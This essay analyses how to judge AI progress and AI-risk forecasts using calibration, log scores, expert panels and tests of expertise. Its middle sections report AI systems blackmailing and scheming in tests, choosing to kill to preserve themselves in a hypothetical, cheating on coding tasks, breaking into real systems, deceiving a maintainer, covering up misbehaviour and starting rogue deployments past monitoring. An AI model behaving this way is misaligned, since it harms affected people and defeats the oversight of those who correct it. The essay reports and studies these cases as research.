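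Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. He chose which forecasts to include, and several concern closely related abilities, so his list is not a random sample.

Over nine months, the panel raised its estimates of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the average rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Carlsmith's rule allows such a change if something surprised the panelists.

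### Too wide, too narrow or in the wrong place

If forecast ranges are too wide, results almost always fall near the middle. If they are too narrow, results fall outside them too often, on both sides. Results that keep falling on the same side suggest that the ranges are centred in the wrong place.

There is little sign that forecasters' intervals were too wide. In the 2025 survey, about 77% of the 80% intervals contained the result, and nearly all would have contained it if they had been far too wide. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the 906 intervals covered only seven results, so when one result surprised everybody, as revenue did, dozens of people missed it together. Also, only about a third of participants gave intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

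Most of the larger errors were in the forecasts' central estimates. In the tournament, all four AI results were better than forecasters expected. In 2025 the medians were too low for hacking, computer use and revenue, and too high for programming and public concern. In 2026 AI's abilities again mostly exceeded the forecasts. Some intervals were also too narrow, most obviously those for revenue, but widening them would have only partly fixed the problem.

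Suppose a forecaster expects a result of 40% on a test and represents her uncertainty by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The result is 60%. Her forecast would have scored 1.2 bits better if she had doubled the width of the curve, and 2.2 bits better if she had kept the width and moved the centre to 50%. If the result had been 40%, the wider curve would have scored 1 bit worse than her original.

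Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one. He also extended scores in a straight line, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is often as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

A halfway figure can also misrepresent what a forecaster believes. Suppose the slower trend leads to a score of 40% and the faster one to 90%, and she thinks them equally likely. An interval from 60% to 70% would miss the score whichever trend continues. Her forecast should have one peak near 40% and another near 90%, even though this makes it wider.

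If most forecasters chose the wrong trend, that one mistake could explain their misses on mathematics, programming and revenue. The misses are strong evidence that the forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but not a dozen independent reasons to distrust them.

Critics should not treat an AI risk model's uncertainty about the speed of progress as a fault in itself. A pessimist who gave rapid progress a 30% chance in 2022 and spread the rest over slower paths would have beaten most superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions. An optimist with the same view of speed would have done just as well.

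### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of behaviour

Nearly all of these results concern what AI systems can do or how much people use them, whereas Ruth's forecast is about which of several possible actions a system will take. A system that can rewrite its own test may instead admit that it failed, and an accurate forecast of its programming ability does not show which it will do.

The 2025 survey came closest to covering behaviour with four questions about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, and Epoch AI counts the other three as having risen. On those three, the medians lost 3.1 bits in total, slightly more than the 3 bits that answering 50% each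 time would have lost.

Even that comparison depends on a disputed answer. OpenAI changed its system of risk levels in April 2025, and AI Digest said at the time that it would not be able to settle the question about weapons. Without that question, the medians lost 1.4 bits, less than the 2 bits lost by answering 50%. Three questions are also too few to show much. The risk levels measure a model's dangerous abilities before OpenAI adds safeguards, not how often the model misuses them.

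None of the survey's eleven questions was about how often a system would deceive its testers, cheat or resist correction. The tournament's AI questions that had answers by 2025 were about benchmarks and other measures of progress. Scores on either set of questions therefore cannot show whether a forecaster understands the motives of AI systems.

Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of 2026 some AI systems would be operating outside anyone's control and could withstand the US military. If that does not happen, she will lose only 0.007 bits more than someone who said it was impossible, so the outcome will hardly distinguish the two forecasts. She also wrote that she expected nothing too extreme in 2026, partly to answer people who think that anyone worried about AI must predict disaster within minutes.

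A better test would use behaviour that happens often enough to be counted. Before a new system appears, researchers could publish the tasks, the exact definition of a faked solution, and each forecaster's probabilities for how often the system will fake one. They should include the two simple formulas that individuals failed to beat in the tournament. One would predict that the new system will fake solutions as often as the last one did, and the other would extend the trend over the last few systems. If Ruth's forecast is wide but beats both formulas, it reflects knowledge of how AI systems behave. If either formula beats her over many tasks and several systems, she has missed information already in the record.

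## What rival risk models predicted about AI behaviour

If optimists and pessimists expect the same behaviour from AI systems over the next few years, observing that behaviour cannot show which side is right. Kokotajlo thought that people who agreed powerful AI was coming did largely expect the same behaviour. In 2023, forecasting researchers brought both sides into one project and collected their numerical forecasts.

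### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues; report 2024, article in *Risk Analysis* 2025) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of these participants.

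For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to new government and public attention to AI risk. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap.

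The organisers and participants proposed about 250 questions that might change minds by 2030, and everyone forecast the answers to the most promising ones. The table gives the median forecasts for six of them. The last two columns show, in bits, how strongly each answer would favour one group's forecast over the other's.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
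| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Concerned, 4.6 | Sceptics, 0.4 |
| Developers try to disable an expensive system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Concerned, 2.6 | Sceptics, 0.4 |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Concerned, 2.5 | Sceptics, 0.2 |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI pursuing means useful for almost any goal | 65% | 14% | Concerned, 2.2 | Sceptics, 1.3 |
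| A model shows that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% | 5% | Concerned, 1.6 | Sceptics, 0.2 |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Sceptics, 1.0 | Concerned, 0.2 |

These optimists and pessimists made different predictions about things that people can observe within a few years. The mathematical question already has an answer, because its list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026. That favours the sceptics' forecast by one bit, but the sceptics had thought a solution would make almost no difference to the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant had expected to be slightly less worried with a solution than without one.

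### What an answer is worth

Two groups can make different forecasts on a question even if its answer wouldn't help either group judge the risk of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve her log score on whether a catastrophe will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how informative the best questions were with the example of a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She gives a 20% chance to an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her uncertainty about catastrophe starts at 0.81 bits, and learning whether the event happened would reduce it to 0.77 bits on average, a drop of about 5%. The single most informative question would reduce the median concerned participant's uncertainty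 by about the same percentage. It would reduce the median sceptic's by nearly 10%, though the sceptic had much less uncertainty to begin with.

The questions that mattered most to one group mostly mattered little to the other. Concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research, while sceptics cared about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. But each group had only 11 people, so many of these rankings could be due to chance.

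The best shared question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would find the dangerous capabilities in the first row of the table. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Their example is a pair with the aliases Blake and Yael:

- Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and would stay very close to that whatever the answer. He gives a yes a 15% chance.
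- Yael puts the risk at 22.9%. A yes would raise her estimate to 30.5%, and a no would lower it to 19.4%. She gives a yes a 31.5% chance.

A yes would widen the gap between them from about 23 percentage points to 30, and a no would narrow it to 19. The researchers averaged these results using a 22% chance of a yes, a compromise between the two forecasts. On average, the gap shrinks by about one point.

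Yael should not expect the gap between her estimate and Blake's to shrink. She puts the chance of a yes at 31.5%, which makes her possible future estimates average 22.9%, her current estimate. The expected narrowing comes from Blake's belief that Yael will probably get reassuring news. If the two had agreed on the chance of a yes, neither could have expected the gap in percentage points to shrink. This is a general obstacle to finding questions that bring people together.

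Different expectations about timing also help explain why so much disagreement would last until 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, including outcomes less extreme than extinction, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

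The participants were not very good at predicting how they would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet one lowered his from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because of growing public and political attention. The researchers also asked twice about the risk of existential catastrophe after two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put that risk at 37%. When participants spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting figure. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

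Each of these people had given a number in advance, so none of them was reasoning like Martin. But "worried experts" do not share a single model, so one of them could say that events had confirmed her fears if two such disasters happened, and another could say the same if they didn't. An outsider therefore has to judge each person by their own forecast.

### The dangerous-capabilities question in 2026

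METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it is plausible that these agents could have started a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents operate by themselves without any person knowing, and that they had a motive for doing so. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes the agents as having means, motive and opportunity. In part of the research, a person imagined being an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and tried to work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

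METR concluded that agents inside companies could plausibly start a minimal deployment, but this is not clearly a yes under the 2023 rules. Evaluators would have to conclude that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources effectively and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Starting a deployment is easier than keeping it going while people try to stop it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong had already pointed out that one version of the criteria is much harder to meet than the others. The most advanced models run on specialised hardware, and meeting that version would be an engineering project for a human team. The question stays open until the end of 2030.

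If the answer turns out to be yes, the median sceptic will lose 6.6 bits and the median concerned participant 2 bits. If it is no, they will lose about 0.01 and 0.4 bits. The sceptics also committed to changing their estimate of catastrophe if the answer is yes. Karger explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. They expected to learn little from the question only because they thought a yes was so unlikely.

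One sceptic, using the alias James, explained in 2023 why a yes would not worry him much. The capabilities might barely exist, they might appear only in tests, and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. He can fairly repeat these reasons after a yes because he gave them beforehand, but a sceptic who had promised a tenfold increase cannot fairly use them.

The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. One would have raised his estimate by 10 percentage points, because a yes would mean dangerous AI was closer than he had thought. Another would have been a little less worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch such abilities in time.

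Even a clear demonstration that AI systems can copy themselves would mainly be evidence of what they can do, since a system with that ability may never try. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about what these systems want, and both sides look for evidence in how systems have misbehaved.

### Alien drives or human drives

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give six examples of misbehaviour that they think fit their theory of "alien drives", in which AI systems pursue strange aims that only mostly coincide with being helpful. They contrast this with a theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice", which they attribute to AI companies. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are examples of distinctly human behaviour. When Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler's ideas, for example, it was copying a real person.

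Both sides can be right about these comparisons, because they chose different rivals. Suppose the easy-niceness theory gives a 5% chance that a leading model will regularly cheat on programming tasks, and the alien-drives and human-drives theories each give 40%. If a leading model does regularly cheat, the odds of alien drives over easy niceness rise eightfold, but the odds between alien drives and human drives don't change.

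To distinguish alien from human drives, each side would have had to make predictions that the other thought unlikely. The table gives one plausible set of such predictions for the six cases.

| Case | What alien drives could have predicted | What human drives could have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests | It will do this even for aims that no person would have | It will do this mainly where a person in its position might |
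| Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario | Models with very different trained personalities will do so at similar rates | Rates will depend strongly on the personality that developers train |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks | It will cheat in ways that no programmer would think worthwhile | It will cheat more under pressure and less when it expects to be caught |
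| Grok made antisemitic statements | Many outbursts will fit no human ideology | Outbursts will copy ideologies that exist |
| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update | Flattery will continue long after users stop enjoying it | Flattery will stop at about the point where a human flatterer would stop |
| Chatbots drew some users into delusion or suicide | They will encourage a delusion in situations where almost no person would | They will do so about as often as human companions do |

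Supporters of either theory might prefer other predictions, but they needed to make them before the cases came to light. Barnett and colleagues cite no such forecast in their reply, and neither do the passages they quote from the supplement. Under the table's predictions, the Grok case favours human drives. The cheating and the flattery are hard to count for either theory, because a badly chosen reward could produce both without any drive worth calling "alien" or "human".

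Six examples are also weak evidence about how common misbehaviour is. Suppose one theory implies serious misbehaviour in one conversation in a thousand, and another implies it in one in a hundred thousand. In a million conversations, the first predicts about 1,000 cases and the second about 10. Someone who searches those conversations for six examples will almost certainly find them if the first theory is right, and has a 93% chance of finding them if the second is. Finding six examples is therefore only about 0.1 bits of evidence for the first theory, while a careful count would show which theory is right. Barnett and colleagues stress that these behaviours are rare, but they do not say how rare their theory requires them to be.

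The two sides come closest to a real test when they discuss jailbreaks, which are unusual inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current models act in alien ways on such inputs, and that this is a reasonable guide to how a smarter AI would act in unfamiliar surroundings. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate in surroundings chosen to confuse it. That may be right, but it only addresses whether the behaviour is relevant to a superintelligence. If current models respond to strange inputs as no human would, that is still evidence against the claim that their drives are simply human.

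Even if human drives explained AI behaviour best, that would not show that AI is safe, since people blackmail and kill. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be, should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to people. The six cases are not evidence for or against this argument, which is about which risks are acceptable.

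The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration made a relevant forecast before any of the six cases. They gave a 65% chance that there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations, in different areas, of "instrumental convergence", while the sceptics gave 14%. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources or staying switched on. AI systems protecting themselves in tests is the kind of result the concerned group expected. But the median participant in each group said that four such demonstrations would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. One concerned participant explained that the demonstrations would not be very difficult to produce. People who said in 2023 that the demonstrations would not change their estimate can claim credit for the forecast, but they can't now treat the results as a reason for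 greater alarm.

### Break-ins during security tests

The evidence from 2026 is more serious, because AI systems affected people outside the tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

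A model that had secret aims and knew it had reached real systems would have had reason to hide what it had done. The absence of concealment is therefore some evidence against the secret-aims version of the alien-drives theory, and for a different worry, that training makes models so intent on finishing tasks that they ignore reasons to stop. A pessimist who held the secret-aims version before September should have become slightly less confident in it, even if the incidents made her more worried overall. However, the evidence on concealment is mixed, since METR's *Updates* include a warning from October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

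Barnett and colleagues hold that models learn what developers train them to do. They could say that these models broke in because they had learned to complete hacking exercises, but if the models had stopped, they could have said that the models had learned to respect other people's property. For the incidents to support their view, they would have needed to predict what a model does when its instructions describe a simulation and the evidence suggests otherwise. The same is true of Yudkowsky and Soares. The number of accidental connections also matters, because four break-ins out of ten would be much worse than four out of ten thousand.

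### The replay experiment

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, and it says that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

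An obvious excuse for the model's attacks is that it thought no real people were involved. The institute (October 2026) tested this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the excuse were correct, the model should have attacked less often, but it did not. Someone could still argue that the model disbelieved what it was told, but that new claim would need its own test.

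When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This bears on the argument about GPT-4 in which Soares told Barnett that knowing what is right was never the hard part. If Soares is right, we would expect models to sometimes call an attack harmful and carry it out anyway. He deserves credit for distinguishing between knowing what is right and doing it before the experiment was run, but he did not say how often models would act against their own judgments. The result is also consistent with Barnett's claim that models understand human values, since this one apparently did.

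The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less. Optimists can take this as a sign that developers are finding and fixing problems, as Barnett and colleagues predicted they would. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so pessimists can answer that the models have become better at recognising tests.

These explanations make different predictions about the individual runs. Suppose, for illustration, that an older model attacks in 40% of runs and a newer one in 16%, and that the newer one mentions being tested in 60% of its runs. If recognising the test explains the whole improvement, the newer model will never attack in the runs where it mentions the test and will still attack in 40% of the others, which gives 16% overall. If better training explains the improvement, the newer model may attack in about 16% of both kinds of run. Researchers who saw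 only the totals could not tell which explanation was right. The separate figures would favour one explanation, though not conclusively, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. S.K., who defended Yudkowsky and Soares on LessWrong, had suggested that advanced systems know when people are testing them, and attaching such rates to that suggestion would make it a real prediction.

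### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. Agents also cheated on new tasks afterwards. Seeing the cheat rejected did little to stop them from cheating.

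That last result is the most useful for comparing explanations. A rejected cheat should have discouraged agents if they had a hidden wish to cheat and held back for fear of failure, or if they were learning the rules from what happened to their teammates. A tendency to copy whatever others do fits the results better. People often copy each other, but they also take notice when somebody else gets caught. Barnett and colleagues could therefore count this as support for human drives only if a theory of those drives had predicted beforehand which tendency would win. Vaid's preregistration shows that he did not invent his hypotheses afterwards, but it does not make his results successful predictions by either side in the argument about doom.

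In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Suppose Ruth had watched only agents without cheating neighbours and gave every agent a 2% chance of cheating. Her forecast could have been perfectly calibrated for the situation she had studied, but for agents with a cheating neighbour she would lose about 1.5 bits more per agent than a forecaster who said 44%. (These extra losses are not 1.5 bits of independent evidence per agent, because agents in one network influence one another.) A risk model that predicts how a single system behaves, whether reassuring or frightening, therefore needs further assumptions to predict how a team of systems will behave.

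### What the optimists ruled out

In its strong form, the theory that AI is easy to make nice predicted that leading models would not regularly cheat or carry out attacks that they themselves call harmful. They have done both, so anyone who held that theory should now have much less confidence in it. But this description of the theory comes from Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett and colleagues do not defend it, and they accept that current systems misbehave.

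The sceptics of 2023 ruled out less, but they gave probabilities. They put a 5% chance on developers trying to disable an expensive system after it sought power. That now looks low, because the incidents of 2026 involved hacking and manipulating people, both of which are on the question's list of power-seeking behaviours. The incidents do not settle the question by themselves, since developers must also try to disable or destroy the system in response. The sceptics' 5% for a demonstration of sustained deception also looks low, but it is not settled either. Deceiving one software maintainer during a test is a step towards it, but the question requires a significant example in which a model shows that it can keep deceiving human experts.

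Barnett and colleagues made several claims in November 2025 that events could have contradicted within a year. One was that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (getting a reward by cheating), which implies that new kinds of misbehaviour are unlikely. The cheating in Vaid's experiments fits this claim well. The reckless break-ins fit it less closely, although models had already schemed in tests by then. The claim has held up reasonably well, partly because "direct precedent" is a loose phrase.

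They also expected people to notice and correct problems in AI systems while the systems were still too weak to take over. The lower attack rate of newer models supports this if better training explains the drop. They would be wrong if the same problem survived several generations of models, or if developers could not see it. On whether developers can see problems, METR lists exercises in which staff spent three weeks testing the internal monitoring at Anthropic and at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses at both. These exercises show that problems can escape notice, but not that they will continue to, since the companies can now fix the weaknesses.

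Their claim that training makes behaviour predictable is the hardest to grade. It implies that trained systems should seldom surprise their developers, but they never said how seldom, so it is unclear how much the surprising behaviour in the security tests counts against it. Barnett's own use of GPT-4 as evidence shows what a definite commitment would involve. Suppose he thought GPT-4's good behaviour was twice as likely if alignment generalises well as if it does not, which is one bit of evidence for his view. If he thinks the result of the replay experiment is half as likely on his view as on the alternative, that result cancels the bit.

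## How to tell deep uncertainty from evasive content

An outsider who hears a vague claim about AI could follow Popper and demand that the speaker rule something out before taking the claim seriously. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that this demand fails to expose people who know nothing if they are willing to guess.

### Calling one colour impossible

In the simplest example, Alice is about to draw a ball from an urn. The ball can be any of *n* colours, and she knows nothing about the mixture. Bob says he has looked inside. If he told her that every colour was possible, no draw could prove him wrong, so Alice insists that he name one colour as impossible. She pays him for his answer, and he owes her a penalty if she then draws that colour.

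If Bob has looked inside, he names the rarest of the *n* colours, which makes up at most 1/*n* of the balls. If he hasn't, he picks a colour at random, and the chance that Alice draws it is exactly 1/*n*, whatever the urn contains.

Suppose there are five colours, the payment is $25 and the penalty is $100. If Bob is ignorant, he owes the penalty one time in five, so he expects to make $5. If Alice raises the penalty to $150, he expects to lose $5 and refuses. But Bob would expect the same loss if he had looked inside and found equal numbers of every colour, so the higher penalty also drives away experts when the draw is hard to predict. Asking Bob to rule out two colours has the same flaw, because an ignorant Bob then fails two times in five, and so does an expert with an evenly mixed urn.

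Collecting more data does not help Alice either. Suppose she keeps flipping a coin and demands a theory that keeps making claims the flips could refute. Bob writes down a random sequence of 20 heads and tails and claims that the first 20 flips will not match it. He does the same for the next 21 flips with a random sequence of 21, then for the next 22, and so on. However the coin lands, the chance that any of these claims ever fails is about one in 500,000. If Alice increases the penalty, Bob can start with a longer sequence.

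The proof assumes that Alice has no opinion of her own about the urn, can't tell whether Bob chose at random, and must offer terms every real expert would accept. It also assumes that an ignorant Bob judges an offer by its worst case. This last assumption strengthens the result because it makes him as reluctant as possible to accept.

The assumption about Alice fits AI less well, because testers know how earlier systems behaved. If Martin had to rule out one result of Ruth's programming test and chose one that was common in the past, the testers would doubt him immediately. But he could look up past results and rule out the rarest one without knowing anything the testers don't.

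### Rewards for hits and penalties for misses

Alice might instead pay Bob only when the evidence supports his theory. Olszewski and Sandroni call this a verification contract, and they show that it fails too, because ignorant experts would accept any such contract that informed experts would accept. Bob would not pay even a small fee to learn the truth, because he can choose his theory at random in a way that guarantees him almost as much as knowing the truth would. Public commentators often work under similar terms, since they gain attention from a prediction that comes true and lose little from one that fails.

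Some refutation contracts, in which Alice pays in advance and Bob pays if the evidence goes against him, deter the ignorant. Suppose they observe one swan per period. Bob announces a theory that gives a probability to every possible sequence of white and other swans. Alice then picks a number *m* large enough that Bob's theory gives a probability of at most 1% to seeing only white swans for at least *m* periods and then a swan of another colour. She can always find one, because the probability of such a late first exception shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. She pays Bob 10 cents, and he pays her a dollar if the late exception occurs.

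If Bob knows the true probabilities, he expects to make at least 9 cents. If he knows nothing and picks his theory at random, some waiting time is long enough to refute at least 90% of the theories he might pick. If the first exception arrives after that time, he expects to lose at least 80 cents. Bob therefore refuses if he fears the worst case.

Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge the weakness that an ignorant Bob fails only if this special sequence of swans appears. If he thought the sequence unlikely, he would take the 10 cents.

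### Passing a calibration check without knowing much

Calibration checks have the same problem as verification contracts. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a person who knows nothing about a series of events can choose forecasts partly at random and be almost certain to end up calibrated, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni explain in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009) that the same is true of every test that uses only the forecasts a person made along the way and what then happened.

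They constructed a test that nobody can be sure of passing by such methods, which also uses what Bob's theory predicted for sequences of events that never occurred. But if Bob has a finite list of theories in mind and one of them is true, he can still choose at random in a way that will very probably pass even this test.

An expert can also pass a calibration check while hiding most of what she knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which each day's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as the day before. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Another expert, who may gain from keeping her audience unsure, blurs these forecasts into 60% and 40%. Over the ten days in the example, both are perfectly calibrated. Under the log score, the honest forecasts lose 7.2 bits and the blurred ones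 lose 9.7, but this reveals the blurring only because someone published the honest forecasts for comparison.

An AI company that knows how often its model misbehaves could make its forecasts less precise in the same way. Its published uncertainty would be calibrated, and outsiders could easily mistake it for honest uncertainty.

### Experts who can learn

All these results treat an expert as someone who already knows the right probabilities. This assumption fits advanced AI poorly, because honest experts in the field are often as unsure as everybody else. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) instead defines an expert as someone who can find out more. A specialist and a non-specialist may give the same odds on a clinical trial, but only the specialist knows how to design a small pilot study and interpret its results.

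The numerical example has two possible outcomes, which can be read as the success and failure of a trial. Under one theory the trial has a 3/4 chance of success, and under the other a 3/4 chance of failure. A pilot study points to the correct theory 3/4 of the time. Alice asks Bob to name the outcome he thinks will not happen, and he is penalized if it does.

Suppose Bob thinks the two theories are equally likely. Without the study, he has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty whichever outcome he names. With the study, he names the opposite of what it suggests, and his chance of paying falls to 3/8. He pays if the study is right but the trial goes against the odds (3/4 × 1/4), or if the study is wrong and the trial follows the odds (1/4 × 3/4).

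Now let Alice pay 7 for Bob's answer and charge a penalty of 16, and let the study cost 0.5.

| | Chance of the penalty | Payment | Expected penalty | Cost of study | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3/8 | 7 | 6 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Charlatan | 1/2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | −1 |

The expert accepts the contract and the charlatan refuses it, although both started at 50%. If they could not learn anything before answering, no contract would separate them, because any terms acceptable to every expert would also be acceptable to every charlatan.

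"Charlatan" here means anyone who can't carry out the study, including an honest amateur. The contract deters only charlatans who know that they are ignorant. One who believes that success has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 6.4 if he rules out failure, so he accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that every expert accepts can deter every charlatan regardless of his beliefs. Alice would have to identify the overconfident ones later, from their scores.

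Alice also needs to know roughly what learning costs. If the study cost more than 1, an expert at even odds would turn down these terms, and Alice would have to raise the payment. If it cost 2 or more, she would also have to raise the penalty, because the study saves the expert only 2 when the penalty is 16. The method still works if the charlatan can learn a little, as long as the expert can learn sufficiently more.

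Whitmeyer and Zhang cite evidence that real forecasters differ in this ability. In geopolitical tournaments, people who revised their forecasts more often looked up more information and became more accurate over time. How often they revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their initial forecasts, so a listener who compared only those forecasts would not have known whom to follow.

In a related test, from *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010), the expert must name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows the process passes, and an ignorant one can't pass by cheating. The test works only for theories that people can learn from data, such as the standard models in statistics. If a theory can take any form, no such test exists.

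### Comparing two forecasters

Alice's task is easier if she can consult two forecasters. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple reputation test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is equivalent to comparing the forecasters' log scores. It can fail only when the uninformed forecaster's predictions stay close to the informed one's, and then Alice loses little by following the wrong person.

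An ignorant forecaster can meet a fixed standard by guessing at random, but his guesses will keep scoring worse than those of a rival who knows the truth.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) turns the likelihood ratio into a pair of ranks that add up to one, and proves that this is essentially the only method that treats both forecasters alike, gives each a fair chance of coming out ahead and rarely prefers the wrong one. But the method cannot show that the winner is any good. If rain falls on half of all days, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 10%, the first gains an average of 0.7 bits a day over the second, even though both are wrong and a forecaster who always said 50% would beat them.

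Comparing forecasters may reveal nothing when none of them is informed. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, note that two ignorant forecasters can both pass a comparative test, even with unlimited data. They suggest a contract that exploits each forecaster's fear that the other knows more. Each receives a small fee plus her rival's Brier penalty minus her own.

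Suppose the true chance of an event is either 25% or 75%, each forecaster collects a $2 fee for competing, and a full point of Brier penalty is worth $100. An ignorant forecaster does best to say 50%. Against an informed rival he would lose $6.25 on average, or $4.25 after the fee, so he stays out if he fears she is informed. An informed forecaster always expects to make at least $2. But if two ignorant forecasters both say 50%, each collects the fee and neither learns that the other was guessing.

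In arguments about AI, people on the same side read the same books and may publish similar numbers, so their agreement would not show that any of them is informed. One remedy is for the listener to compare forecasters with a rival forecast of her own. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, describes a test in which the forecaster competes with the tester's own beliefs, which she updates as evidence arrives. The test separates informed from ignorant forecasters in most cases that the tester considers likely. It fails some informed forecasters when the tester quickly learns the true probabilities herself, but she no longer needs the forecasters then. A rough version for AI could compare every forecaster with a formula that predicts no change.

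### Five signs and their opposites

No sign can prove that a person is informed, but these results suggest some signs to look for in a risk model. Those signs have opposites, many of which the philosopher Maarten Boudry has catalogued. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) draws on his earlier work with Johan Braeckman to describe how astrology, conspiracy theories and similar beliefs survive contrary evidence. He calls an argument added to protect a belief an immunising strategy, and protection that is part of the belief itself an epistemic defence mechanism. Believers need not be dishonest, because a theory can supply excuses to people who sincerely accept it.

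**Honest uncertainty uses probabilities that are fixed in advance and add up to 100%.** The proof that the true probabilities score best on average depends on this condition, and Martin's four claims of 90% break it because they add up to 360%. Evasive content lets the meaning of a prediction change afterward. When Christ's expected return in 1873–74 did not visibly happen, Jehovah's Witnesses said that he had returned as an invisible spirit. A theorist can do the same with the word "misaligned" if he uses it to mean seeking power when he makes predictions and giving bad advice when he counts his successes.

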